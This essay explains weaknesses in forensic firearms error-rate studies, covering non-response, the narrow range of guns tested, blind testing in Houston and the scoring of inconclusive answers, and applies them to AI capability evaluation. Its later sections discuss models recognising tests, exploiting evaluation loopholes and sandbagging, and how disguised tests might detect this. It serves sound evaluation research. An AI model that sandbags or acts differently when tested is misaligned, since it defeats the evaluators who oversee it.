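Khan and Carriquiry checked how many expert witnesses would have met these conditions. They searched a legal database and found the CVs of 60 people who presented themselves as experts in matching ammunition to guns. About 63% were AFTE members and 65% had a public employer, but only 38% met both conditions. Accredited laboratories must give their examiners proficiency tests, so leaving out unaccredited laboratories probably lowers the measured error rate.

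This comparison has weaknesses. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that the CVs came disproportionately from federal cases. The FBI researchers also contradict themselves about who could take part in the study. In their accuracy paper, Monson and colleagues write that AFTE membership was not required, and 18 of the 157 participants who answered the question said their laboratory was not accredited. If the accuracy paper is right, the study excluded fewer kinds of examiner than Khan and Carriquiry assumed.

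The participants were still self-selected. Khan and Carriquiry recommend sending invitations to a random sample from a professional body's membership list. Some people would decline, but researchers would know how many and could compare them with those who accepted.

### Answers that never came back

Many of the 256 examiners who initially signed up returned nothing. Others joined later, and 173 eventually took part, but only 79 finished all six packets. The 173 participants left about 35% of their assigned comparisons unanswered across the whole study. In the accuracy round the figure was about 18%, because 59 examiners returned only half of their comparisons. A third of the people who had expressed interest in the FBI fingerprint study also dropped out, but those who stayed skipped almost no comparisons.

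Missing answers make an error rate estimate less precise, but they don't bias it if wrong answers are no more or less likely to be missing than right ones. That is a lot to assume, because an examiner who is unsure about a comparison may put it off, and a busy one may do the easy comparisons first.

In a hypothetical study, researchers assign examiners 1,000 comparisons of items from different guns. The examiners would make 30 false identifications if they answered every comparison, an error rate of 3%, but they leave 180 blank.

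| | Blanks unrelated to errors | Blanks mostly on hard comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons answered | 820 | 820 |
| Errors hidden among the blanks | 5 | 24 |
| Errors the researchers see | 25 | 6 |
| Reported error rate | 3.0% | 0.7% |

In the right-hand column, the researchers report an error rate less than a quarter of the true rate. A larger study with the same pattern of blanks would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the underestimate.

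We can tell which column describes a real study only if we know which comparisons each examiner skipped. Khan and Carriquiry found only two black-box studies with enough public data to calculate non-response separately for each error rate. One was the palm-print study of 226 examiners, in which examiners employed outside the United States were 18% of the participants but made half of the false identifications.

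Khan and Carriquiry looked at the 197 palm-print examiners whose background was known and found that two groups with more errors were also more likely to leave over half of their comparisons blank. Examiners working outside the United States made up 19% of the 197 but 29% of the 49 who left that many blank. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. For the second group, examiners from unaccredited laboratories, the probability was about 3%. The researchers found no such pattern for two other traits linked to errors.

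This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because it links blanks to the kinds of examiner who make more errors, not to the errors themselves. Some examiners may also belong to both groups, in which case the two results partly repeat each other.

The FBI/Ames researchers had not released data of this kind, so Khan and Carriquiry simulated their study. They gave each of 173 simulated examiners 20 different-gun bullet comparisons and left about 18% of the comparisons unanswered. Ten of the examiners were very prone to error, and the other 163 almost never made a mistake. Khan and Carriquiry then varied the chance that an examiner would skip a comparison they would have got wrong. When that chance was 87%, the answered comparisons reproduced the published false-positive rate of 0.7% and the published numbers of examiners with no errors, one error, or more. If the examiners had answered every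 comparison, the false-positive rate would have been 3.6%, about five times as high.

The simulation shows that the published summary was compatible with a much higher error rate, but not that the rate was higher, as Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge. Their ten error-prone examiners would have made false identifications in 55% to 60% of comparisons, whereas the worst bullet examiner in the real study made 4 in 18. When the simulated examiners never skipped a comparison they would have got wrong, ignoring the skipped comparisons made the error rate look too high.

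Monson and colleagues later released part of the data, and it did not fit the simulation. Every false identification came from an examiner who returned all of their comparisons, and the 59 who returned only half made none. This counts against the idea that the error-prone examiners were the ones who dropped out, but doesn't rule it out, because nobody knows how those 59 would have answered the rest or how the volunteers who returned nothing would have done.

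### Guns, ammunition and damaged bullets

A study can involve thousands of comparisons and still sample very few guns. The cartridge cases in the FBI/Ames study came from 37 pistols, 27 of them Berettas of the same model. Cuellar and colleagues report that even among these Berettas, the share of different-gun comparisons that examiners correctly excluded ranged from 26% to 86%, depending on which pistol had supplied the cartridge cases.

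The confidence intervals that Monson and colleagues published allow for differences between examiners but not for differences between guns. When Cuellar and colleagues allowed for both, their interval for cartridge cases included false-positive rates of 18% and higher, while the published interval had an upper limit of 1.57%.

A rough calculation, much simpler than the proof by Cuellar and colleagues, shows why a study with so few guns can't rule out a high error rate. Thirty-seven guns make at most 18 pairs that have no gun in common. If each pair counted as one independent trial and none of the 18 produced an error, a true error rate of 18.5% would still be just inside a 95% interval, because 0.815¹⁸ is about 2.5%. Cuellar and colleagues based their figure on the number of guns, the estimated error rate and the design, but not on how the errors were spread across the pistols. Their figure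 shows what the study can't rule out and is not an estimate of how often examiners are wrong.

Forensic error rates can change greatly with the materials tested. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 proficiency test in which about 280 examiners compared four questioned bullets with bullets from a known gun. None of the four matched. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and almost everyone excluded it. For the other three, the false-positive rate was 19%, while large validation studies had reported less than 1%.

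An AFTE committee attributed the errors to the examiners' decisions, including guesses by people who had misunderstood their laboratory's policy. Scurich and Albright think the committee overlooked problems with the test's design and with the discipline itself. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because all three difficult bullets came from the same gun. The test therefore had hundreds of examiners but only one difficult pair of guns, and a different pair might have given a very different error rate.

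*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) describes the Bullet Black Box study, a project of Noblis and the US standards agency NIST in which 49 practising examiners made 3,156 comparisons. The researchers deliberately varied the bullets, which ranged from intact to badly damaged, came from several models of gun, and included both full metal jacket and hollow-point ammunition. Some comparisons involved two questioned bullets and no known gun, as happens when the police have not recovered the weapon.

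NIST's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), written by a working group made up mostly of firearms examiners, explains what the study's results mean for casework. Examiners in the study gave more inconclusive answers for damaged bullets and for bullets from Glock 17 pistols, whose barrels have a different kind of rifling from the other guns. Almost all false exclusions came from comparisons of two different types of ammunition fired by the same gun. Every false identification involved bullets of the same calibre with the same number and width of grooves. Two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false identifications.

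The working group unanimously warned against quoting an overall rate from the study without naming the guns, the ammunition and the condition of the bullets, because such a rate averages over "an arbitrary mix" of these factors. With only one of the easier combinations, a Ruger P95D pistol and a particular full metal jacket bullet, examiners would probably have made many more correct identifications and exclusions than with Glocks. One member, Erich Smith, helped design the FBI/Ames study, so the warning does not come only from the profession's critics. The group also considers the results consistent with the FBI/Ames study. It describes its own evidence as exploratory, good for revealing trends but too small to give precise rates.

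### Can flawed studies still count?

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examiners, including FBI/Ames, and found the same five flaws almost everywhere:

- The researchers did not calculate in advance how many guns, examiners and samples they needed.
- They did not show that their examiners, materials and conditions represented casework.
- They counted inconclusive answers as correct or ignored them when calculating error rates.
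- Their confidence intervals left out the variation between guns, or they gave no interval.
- They did not use suitable statistical methods to deal with missing answers.

A few studies did not have the third or fifth flaw, for example because every participant answered every question. Cuellar and colleagues think any one of the last four flaws makes a validation study unsound. They conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners, "both collectively and individually, remain unknown".

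*Towards cumulative forensic science* (Chin, Growns and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single one of these flaws necessarily prevents a study from contributing to a strong body of research. It therefore objects to the suggestion that a study with some of them is useful only for planning a better one. But it agrees that the research as a whole must avoid the flaws and, judging by Cuellar and colleagues' analysis, has not done so.

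The two groups therefore disagree less about today's error rates than about what imperfect studies can add. Chin and colleagues' argument is strongest when studies have different weaknesses. A study with randomly chosen examiners but few guns could complement one with many guns but only volunteers. When every study relies on volunteers, pooling them only makes the error rate for volunteers more precise, which is why Cuellar and colleagues say that combining the existing studies cannot fix their shared flaws.

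An unrepresentative study can still answer narrower questions. The Bullet Black Box results are good evidence that comparing different types of ammunition can lead examiners to exclude the gun that fired the bullet, although a sample of 49 volunteers isn't enough to establish how often that happens across the profession. An AI evaluator who tests an unrepresentative group of users can also show that some of them get dangerous help from a model, without knowing how common such users will be after release.

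## Do people and models perform differently when they know they are being tested?

Participants in the large studies of fingerprint and firearms examiners knew that researchers would check their answers, which may have made them more careful than usual or less willing to give a definite answer. More representative samples would not fix this problem. A dangerous-capability evaluation has a similar problem if the model can recognise it as a test.

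A blind test avoids the problem because the person taking it can't tell it from ordinary work. Blind tests are hard to run as research studies. Monson and colleagues note that American rules protecting research subjects required that their firearms examiners know they were in a study. A laboratory that checks its own staff has more freedom, and one in Houston has been running blind tests since 2015.

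### What proficiency tests are for

A proficiency test checks whether a particular examiner or laboratory gets the right answers on prepared samples. Accredited laboratories must test their staff regularly, and most of the tests come from commercial suppliers. Scurich and Albright describe the bullet tests sold by Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major supplier. The kit contains bullets from a known gun and four questioned bullets. For each questioned bullet, the examiner reports that the known gun fired it, that it didn't, or that the comparison is inconclusive. CTS then publishes everyone's answers.

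Laboratories use the test results to find staff who fall below a minimum standard or don't follow procedure, and accrediting bodies use them as evidence that a laboratory maintains that standard. Scurich and Albright compare the testing to calibrating an instrument. An instrument that fails calibration shouldn't be trusted, but one that passes may still give wrong readings in the field. Examiners also cite their scores in court as proof of expertise, although the tests were not designed for that.

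Error rates on CTS firearms tests are generally 1% or less, partly because the tests are meant to be fairly easy for a competent examiner. CTS's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them even easier. An easy test can identify someone who should not be doing casework, but it can't distinguish a mediocre examiner from an excellent one or show how often either makes mistakes on difficult evidence.

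Most proficiency tests are also "open", meaning that examiners know they are taking one. Even if nobody told them, the packaging, paperwork and case numbers would often reveal the test, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019).

Open tests also leave out some of the pressures of casework. Detectives may tell an examiner which suspect's gun they believe fired a bullet, and some request forms are worded as requests to match the bullet to that gun. But a test can create expectations too. In the 2023 bullet test, some participants assumed at least one of the questioned bullets had to match the known gun, when none of them did.

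There is little direct evidence on whether examiners make fewer mistakes when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 that sent laboratories both declared test samples and samples disguised as routine submissions. The laboratories made more false positive and more false negative errors on the disguised samples. This suggests that declared tests understate laboratories' error rates, but the study is nearly fifty years old and laboratory instruments have improved since.

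### Koehler's proposal

In *Proficiency tests to estimate error rates in the forensic sciences*, Koehler (2013) called for proficiency tests designed specifically to give judges and jurors a reasonable first estimate of error rates. He argued that jurors can't rationally weigh a reported match unless they know something about how often false matches occur.

Simple arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose examiners declare a match in 90% of comparisons where the suspect's gun fired the bullet and in 1% of comparisons where it didn't. A reported match is then 90 times as likely when the gun fired the bullet as when it didn't. If the false-positive rate is 5%, a match is only 18 times as likely, though the examiner's testimony could sound the same in both cases.

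Existing tests are a poor source for that rate, and CTS states that its tests do not establish error rates for the profession. One reason is how the tests are scored. On the 2023 test, CTS accepted "elimination" because it was true, but it also accepted "inconclusive", which was the most common answer. Scoring by consensus can help a laboratory find staff who depart from normal practice, but it can't expose a mistake that most of the profession makes.

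The kits also differed. One member of the AFTE committee that investigated the 2023 test bought two kits with bullets fired from the same guns. Only one kit had bullets with marks clear enough for definite conclusions. Examiners who gave different answers may therefore have been looking at different evidence.

The test also used a narrow range of material. All the difficult comparisons involved the same pair of guns, and AFTE's *PTRC Final Report* (2024) records that every bullet in the test was the same brand and type.

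None of this refutes Koehler, who was asking for new tests. Those tests would have to meet PCAST's conditions for black-box studies and use kits of equal difficulty. But examiners who took them openly would still know they were being tested.

### How Houston disguises its tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mostly for the city's police, began blind testing in its toxicology section in September 2015. It extended the testing to firearms that December and later to fingerprints, DNA and digital evidence. The blind tests supplement the open proficiency tests that accreditation requires. A separate quality division submits the mock cases, so the examiners have no part in preparing them.

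Hundl and colleagues describe how the laboratory makes mock cases look real. Each case gets a genuine police case number, an invented suspect from a fake-name website, a real Houston street address and a recent offence date. Staff take the evidence to the police property room, where it gets the same barcode label as other evidence. Examiners can see who requested the analysis, so the request must carry a police officer's name. Several officers have agreed to let the laboratory use theirs.

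Staff take similar care with the evidence. For drink-driving cases, they remove the supplier's labels from blood samples with known alcohol levels and put the tubes in an ordinary police kit. For digital cases, they may buy a phone and use it normally for a while so it contains calls, messages and searches. For fingerprints, staff volunteers have their prints entered in the local police database under false names.

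To create mock firearms cases, the laboratory fires guns that the police are about to destroy, guns owned by its staff, or guns from its reference collection, which examiners may recognise. If a case involves more than one gun, staff can mark the bullets and cartridge cases with an ultraviolet pen so that they can later tell which gun fired each one. The marks are invisible during the examination. Since mid-2018, the laboratory has aimed to submit one mock firearms case a month, or about 5% of the section's output.

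Examiners know that some cases are mock ones and have a reason to look for them. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, an examiner who correctly spots a mock case gets a gift card, while one who mistakes a real case for a mock one owes the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, a dollar. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for its supposed history.

Across all sections, the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognized 51 as tests, about one for every 18 they completed. They may have recognized more, since an analyst could suspect a sample was a test without reporting it.

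Disguise also restricts what the laboratory can test, so a blind test that looks exactly like casework to the examiner can still leave out part of the process. The laboratory keeps mock cartridge cases out of the national ballistics database, so they skip a step that real evidence goes through. Mock fingerprint cases involve only property and other non-violent crimes, because prints from more serious crimes might go to state and federal databases, which hold the staff's real identities.

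Houston's blind-testing programme may change the error rate it measures. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can reduce errors by as much as 46%, depending on bias and the penalties examiners face. If examiners take more care because any case could be a test, Houston's results may not apply to laboratories without such a programme.

### No wrong answers, many inconclusive ones

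*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 mock cases that the firearms section completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The eleven examiners who took part had a median of 11.5 years of experience. Excluding fragments unfit for comparison, the cases contained 529 comparisons with a known answer.

| | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
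| Cartridge cases, same gun | 194 | 184 (95%) | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 71 | 24 (34%) | 47 (66%) | 0 |
| Bullets, same gun | 192 | 83 (43%) | 109 (57%) | 0 |
| Bullets, different guns | 72 | 13 (18%) | 59 (82%) | 0 |

The examiners never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun, but they gave no definite answer in 225 of the 529 comparisons (42.5%). (Neuman and colleagues give 40.3%, counting the unfit fragments in the total.) The examiners were good at recognising cartridge cases from the same gun and much less able to tell that items came from different guns. Every time they excluded a bullet, they relied on "class characteristics", coarse features that all guns of a given design share, such as the number of grooves.

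Neuman and colleagues do not count inconclusive answers as errors, and some were certainly reasonable. The laboratory included difficult material to find the limits of its methods, such as bullets from Glock pistols, which tend to leave poor marks. Neuman and colleagues warn that the resulting rate of inconclusive answers may not match the rate in real casework.

These results also describe the laboratory's whole procedure rather than individual examiners, because a second examiner checks every comparison and usually sees the first one's conclusion. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first one's answer. The usual check may therefore catch fewer mistakes than one would expect from two examiners.

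In Houston, the two examiners agreed in nearly all the mock cases. In one documented disagreement, the first examiner called a comparison of two bullets inconclusive, and the second declared an identification. They looked again, noted how distorted the bullets were, and settled on inconclusive. The same gun had fired both bullets, so the second examiner's identification was correct. Inconclusive may still have been the right decision, since allowing identifications from badly distorted bullets could produce false ones in other cases.

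Even here, the correct answers were not always known. For another 12 bullet comparisons, staff had not marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off. The section's manager could not work out the answers with a microscope, so Neuman and colleagues left those comparisons out. Early records also did not always show which gun had produced the evidence, which makes it harder to tell whether an inconclusive answer is due to the material or the examiner.

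### The Hawthorne study

The Hawthorne effect is people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is observing them. There are some indirect signs of it in firearms research. Examiners report that about 20% of their casework examinations are inconclusive, but in some studies the figure is above 50%. An examiner who fears giving a wrong answer on a test can answer "inconclusive" instead.

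Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, worked with Stout and others to look for the effect in the Houston data. Their paper, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), compared mock cases that examiners had recognized as tests with mock cases they had not, rather than blind tests with declared ones. Undark reports that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had spotted the test. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a rate of 40% to about 57%.

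Scurich calls this "direct proof" that examiners behave differently in tests. It is more direct than comparing separate studies, but the mock cases that examiners spotted were not a random sample. They spotted some because the evidence was odd, and the same oddity could have made the evidence harder to compare. Stout says his staff struggle to make bullets that look as if they have passed through a person and hit a wall, so unnaturally clean bullets may also reveal a mock case. Clean bullets would probably be easier to compare, which would hide part of a Hawthorne effect rather than exaggerate it.

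The sample is also very small, with just three of the 11 examiners spotting mock cases. If those three were generally more cautious than their colleagues, spotted cases would have more inconclusive answers even if awareness made no difference. Comparing each examiner's spotted and unspotted cases would remove that problem, but three people are too few to represent the 900 examiners Stout estimates work nationwide.

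Other researchers have criticised the paper, though mostly without giving details in public. Max Guyll, a psychologist at Arizona State University, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, objected that the paper quoted his testimony without important context. He also said that comparing a national study across many agencies with tests inside one laboratory is "comparing apples to oranges". The journal's editor said the journal had opened an investigation because of concerns about the paper. Scurich said the criticisms had little substance.

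Itiel Dror, who studies cognitive bias and has worked with Scurich, took a much stronger opposing view, writing that the Houston data refute the validity of black-box studies as conducted so far. The data don't support so broad a conclusion. The 51 cases that Neuman and colleagues analysed contained no wrong answers, so they can't show whether awareness of being tested changes how often examiners are wrong. They can only show a change in how often examiners give a conclusive answer. Such a change would still matter, because the number of inconclusive answers can strongly affect a reported error rate.

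Examiners' awareness of being tested is also unlikely to explain the whole gap between casework and studies. Houston's examiners gave inconclusive answers in 42.5% of comparisons, about twice the rate in the casework survey, even though they did not recognise most mock cases as tests. The deliberately difficult evidence probably accounts for much of the difference. The counting method may too, because one damaged bullet can produce several inconclusive comparisons in a single case.

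### Evaluation awareness in AI models

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The term does not imply consciousness. A model can respond differently when it detects features that distinguish tests from ordinary use, such as an implausibly tidy set of files.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

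Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often the reasoning a model writes before its answer refers to being in a test. This misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. They can also ask the model directly whether a task is a test, but the question may suggest an idea that would not otherwise have affected its answer.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This increase is a reason to measure awareness repeatedly, since a result from an early version of a model may not hold for the released version. The figures come from a single training run, so they can't be taken as rates for AI models in general.

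The percentage of tests that a model labels as tests should also be compared with the percentage of ordinary requests it labels as tests. A model that labels 20% of each as tests can't tell them apart, while one that labels 20% of tests and 1% of ordinary requests that way can do so to some degree. Evaluators therefore need both the sensitivity and the specificity of the model's recognition, just as they need both for their own verdicts.

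### What awareness does to a capability score

Some evaluations examine how a model behaves, such as whether it will deceive its user if that helps it complete a task. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would in real use. Dangerous-capability evaluations examine what a model can do, and the effect of recognising these tests is harder to predict. The model might refuse, try harder, exploit a loophole in the scoring, or perform as it would have otherwise. The share of tests that a model recognises does not show which of these happened.

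The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Inadequate elicitation also produces a score below the model's real ability, but evaluators can usually reduce that problem with better tools and more effort. A model that sandbags may keep doing so even as evaluators improve their methods.

Underperformance mainly makes clearances less reliable, because evaluators become more likely to miss a dangerous capability. A genuine success is evidence of capability whether or not the model recognised the test. If the model fails, evaluators have to decide whether it was unable to do the task or merely did not do it.

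Evaluators can put an upper limit on how much awareness of being tested lowered a model's score. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks and shows signs of recognising 41 of them as tests. If awareness affected only those 41 tasks, it lowered the score by at most the number of them that the model failed.

| Recognised tasks that the model failed | Observed score | Highest possible score without awareness |
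| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 41 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) |
| 20 of 41 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 35 of 41 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |

If the evaluators' threshold for concern were 50%, awareness could change the verdict in the last two rows but not in the first. However, the calculation assumes that the evaluators detect every case of recognition, so its limit would not apply to a model that recognised a test without showing any sign of it.

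Comparing scores on recognised and unrecognised tasks would not reliably show how recognising a test affects performance, because the tasks a model recognises may be easier or harder than the rest. The Houston comparison has the same weakness. A better experiment would use two equally difficult versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. Evaluators could give the model both versions in separate runs and compare the scores.

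### Could evaluators test a model blind?

A blind test of a model would have to look like ordinary use, just as Houston's blind tests carry police case numbers and barcode labels. Requests would have to read like those of real users, including the vagueness, mistakes and irrelevant detail. Files would need a plausible history, and tools would have to respond as they normally do. Drawing tasks from real use would help with all of this. For example, evaluators could replay past user requests to a new model.

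Tests of dangerous tasks are harder to disguise as real use. An evaluator can make a request for help with a pathogen sound genuine, but can't safely let the model order the materials or direct an attack on a real hospital network. At some point the test has to stop or switch to a simulation, and the model may recognise it then. Evaluators could build more realistic simulations, but connecting cyber tests more closely to real systems increases the risk, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

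Evaluators would also have to check that the disguise works. They could mix test tasks with real ones and ask the model to sort them. They should do this separately from the evaluation, so that the question does not alert the model during the test. If the model sorts no better than chance, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that deliberately underperforms might also sort the tasks badly on purpose.

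Houston's experience is an imperfect guide to testing models. The laboratory can base its test cases on years of real casework, while a new model has had no users before its release. Houston's examiners also differ, so an oddity that one notices may escape the other ten. Copies of one model are much more alike, so a single giveaway repeated across a set of tasks could allow every copy to identify the whole set as tests.

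An examiner who becomes wary during a test can answer "inconclusive", and the laboratory can count those answers, but a model's deliberate failure may look just like a genuine one. Examiners also generally want to appear competent, whereas a model that underperforms to avoid restrictions benefits from appearing incompetent.

Models are easier than people to test repeatedly on the same task. An examiner who compares two bullets openly and then blind may remember them the second time. An evaluator can start each run of a model with no memory of the last, and repeat a task hundreds of times with and without signs of testing. This would give a much more precise estimate of the effect of awareness than three examiners in Houston can provide, but only for that model and the signs of testing that the evaluators varied.

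## How should "inconclusive" and "cannot rule out" be counted?

Houston's firearms examiners made no false identifications or exclusions in their mock cases, but they gave no definite answer in more than 40% of the comparisons. Their error rate is zero only if "inconclusive" answers don't count as errors. Similarly, when the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold, AI developers sometimes say they cannot rule it out and apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

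### One set of answers, three error rates

Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of cartridge cases in which the two cases came from different guns. They wrongly declare 1 match, correctly exclude 60 pairs and call 39 inconclusive.

| What researchers do with the 39 inconclusive answers | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as correct | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| Drop them | 1 of 61 | 1.6% |
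| Count them as errors | 40 of 100 | 40% |

Real results can look much like this. The newsletter Range Report (2020) describes a study with 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. Examiners made 22 false identifications, correctly excluded 1,421 pairs and called 735 inconclusive. The researchers reported an error rate of 1%. The rate would have been 1.5% if they had left out the inconclusive answers and 35% if they had counted them as errors.

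Most researchers keep inconclusive answers in the total but don't count them as errors. Researchers disagree about whether this treats them as correct. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) argued that a study of handwriting examiners had done so. The examiners had wrongly matched 114 of 3,713 samples by different writers, and dropping inconclusive answers from the total raised the error rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. The study's researchers replied in *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) that they had not counted inconclusive answers as correct when calculating how often examiners were right, and that they had also published the 3.6% figure.

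Dropping inconclusive answers can make a much bigger difference than that. In the 2023 proficiency test described earlier, 19% of the answers on the three difficult bullets were false identifications, and almost half were inconclusive. Without the inconclusive answers, the false-positive rate would be 37%.

Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, found an even more extreme case in the FBI/Ames bullet data. Some laboratories forbid examiners to exclude a gun on fine marks alone, and some examiners in the data never did so. When these examiners compared bullets from different guns, their only definite answers were false identifications. Their false-positive rate was therefore 100% when inconclusive answers were dropped and 0.4% when they were included in the total.

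### Can an inconclusive answer be wrong?

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an "inconclusive" answer can be an error. It is the right answer when a bullet is too damaged to compare, but a mistake when the marks are clear enough for the examiner to decide. Researchers who ignore these mistakes reward examiners for avoiding hard decisions. Dror and Scurich would have a panel of experts, or the consensus of the examiners in the study, determine which comparisons deserve an inconclusive answer.

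Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* that, under this proposal, an examiner could correctly exclude a gun and still be marked wrong because the panel thought the evidence insufficient. The panel could also agree on a definite answer that is false. Weller and Morris (2020), in a commentary on Dror and Scurich's paper, objected that the proposal presents agreement between examiners as accuracy.

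Arkes and Koehler take the opposite position. They argue that an inconclusive answer means the available evidence is insufficient. Since it isn't a claim about which gun fired the bullet, it can't be right or wrong about that. Biedermann and Kotsoglou likewise reject the idea of a "forensically correct" answer with no ground truth behind it.

Declining to answer can also be the most sensible choice. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (2019) uses decision theory to argue that "inconclusive" can be defined as precisely as "identification" or "exclusion". For example, suppose a false identification does 100 units of harm, a false exclusion 10 and an inconclusive answer 2. If an examiner is 95% sure that the gun fired the bullet, declaring an identification has an expected harm of 5 units and declaring an exclusion 9.5, so "inconclusive" is the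 best answer. At 99% certainty, the expected harm of an identification falls to 1 unit, so the examiner should declare one.

An inconclusive answer can be sensible for the examiner and still leave researchers with a misleading error rate. Albright (2022) explains in *How to make better forensic decisions* that the inconclusive option gives examiners two cut-offs, one for identifications and one for exclusions, and they can call any difficult comparison that falls between the two inconclusive. If researchers drop the inconclusive answers, the error rate covers only the comparisons that examiners chose to decide. Scurich and Albright therefore want proficiency tests to score every answer.

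Luby and Kadane look for a middle way by asking whether the inconclusive answers come from particular examiners or particular comparisons. In their example, eight examiners judge the same four pairs, and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. The cause lies with the examiners if two of them called every pair inconclusive and the other six called none, and with the pair if all eight called the same one inconclusive. Luby and Kadane treat only the share due to examiners as potential errors.

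By this measure, examiners accounted for 6.5% of the inconclusive answers on same-finger pairs in the FBI/Noblis fingerprint study and 53% of those on same-gun pairs in the FBI/Ames bullet data. The method reveals inconsistency well but, like consensus scoring, can't detect excessive caution that all examiners share.

### The dispute over 1,811 comparisons

Guyll and colleagues had 228 examiners each make eight comparisons of cartridge cases from two models of pistol, the Beretta 92FS and the HiPoint C9. The guns had been in circulation among the public.

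| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same gun (911 comparisons) | 851 (93.4%) | 59 (6.5%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Different guns (900 comparisons) | 5 (0.6%) | 323 (35.9%) | 572 (63.6%) |

The examiners made six errors in 1,429 definite answers. They correctly excluded about 99% of the different-gun pairs if we drop the inconclusive answers, and about 64% if we keep them.

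Inconclusive answers were about 5.5 times as common for different guns as for the same gun. An inconclusive result in this study was therefore evidence that the suspect's gun had not fired the cartridge case, and Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence. Luby and Kadane found the opposite pattern for fingerprints. Examiners in the FBI/Noblis study were 2.2 times as likely to give no definite answer when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers.

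Gary Wells, a co-author of the cartridge-case study, later reanalysed the data with Andrew Smith. In Lab Manager's *Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, a reprinted university press release, Smith claims that examiners "almost certainly knew" that most of their inconclusive comparisons were mismatches. The two researchers suggest that some examiners may be reluctant to hurt the police and prosecutors who employ them. They also blame the question examiners have to answer, which is whether the same gun fired both cases. An examiner may see a clear mismatch but worry that someone altered the gun between shots.

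Smith and Wells report that examiners called 32% of mismatches inconclusive but only 1% of matches. These percentages fit the HiPoint comparisons in the published data. For the Berettas, which leave fewer marks, examiners called 39% of mismatches and 12% of matches inconclusive, so these calls distinguished the two groups much less clearly. The pattern also can't establish what examiners knew or whom they favoured, since a laboratory rule against excluding guns on fine marks would produce it too.

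In *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*, Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024) criticise the original study, by Guyll and colleagues, for assuming that an unbiased juror starts from even odds that the suspect's gun fired the cartridge case. Guyll and colleagues estimate that an identification multiplies the odds by about 177, which takes such a juror from 50% to 99.4%. A juror who started from 1 in 1,000, because many other guns could have been used, would reach only 15%. The examiners' performance is the same in both cases, so the starting odds need separate justification.

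### The Texas tables

A firearms examiner at Nanon Williams's murder trial got the calibre of a bullet wrong. After a complaint about the conviction, the Texas Forensic Science Commission, which accredits the state's crime laboratories, advised examiners not to present error rates from black-box studies as a measure of accuracy in a specific case (*Final Report on Complaint*, 2024).

They base their alternative on *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), by Swofford, Lund and colleagues at NIST. The paper describes a hypothetical method that always answers "inconclusive". This method makes no false identifications or exclusions, but it is useless. The Commission had already seen a real example at a Fort Worth laboratory, whose proficiency-testing policy allowed examiners to default to "inconclusive". The laboratory has since changed the policy.

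Under the Commission's proposal, each laboratory would publish a two-by-three table like the one above, with a row for each true state and a column for each answer. The data should come from tests of the laboratory's own procedure. The Commission's example pools the results for bullets and cartridge cases from Houston's mock cases, where examiners answered "inconclusive" for 31% of same-gun pairs and 74% of different-gun pairs.

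Swofford and colleagues show that two methods can have the same error rates even though their inconclusive answers favour opposite conclusions. In their example, both methods have false-positive and false-negative rates of 1%. The first gives an inconclusive answer for 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, so an inconclusive answer favours different sources by four to one. The second has those percentages reversed, so an inconclusive answer favours the same source by four to one.

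The Commission also wants a three-by-three table of how often two examiners agree. Its example is the FBI/Ames bullet comparisons, where a second examiner repeated 83% of the first examiner's identifications but only 37% of the exclusions. Most of the exclusions that weren't repeated became inconclusive.

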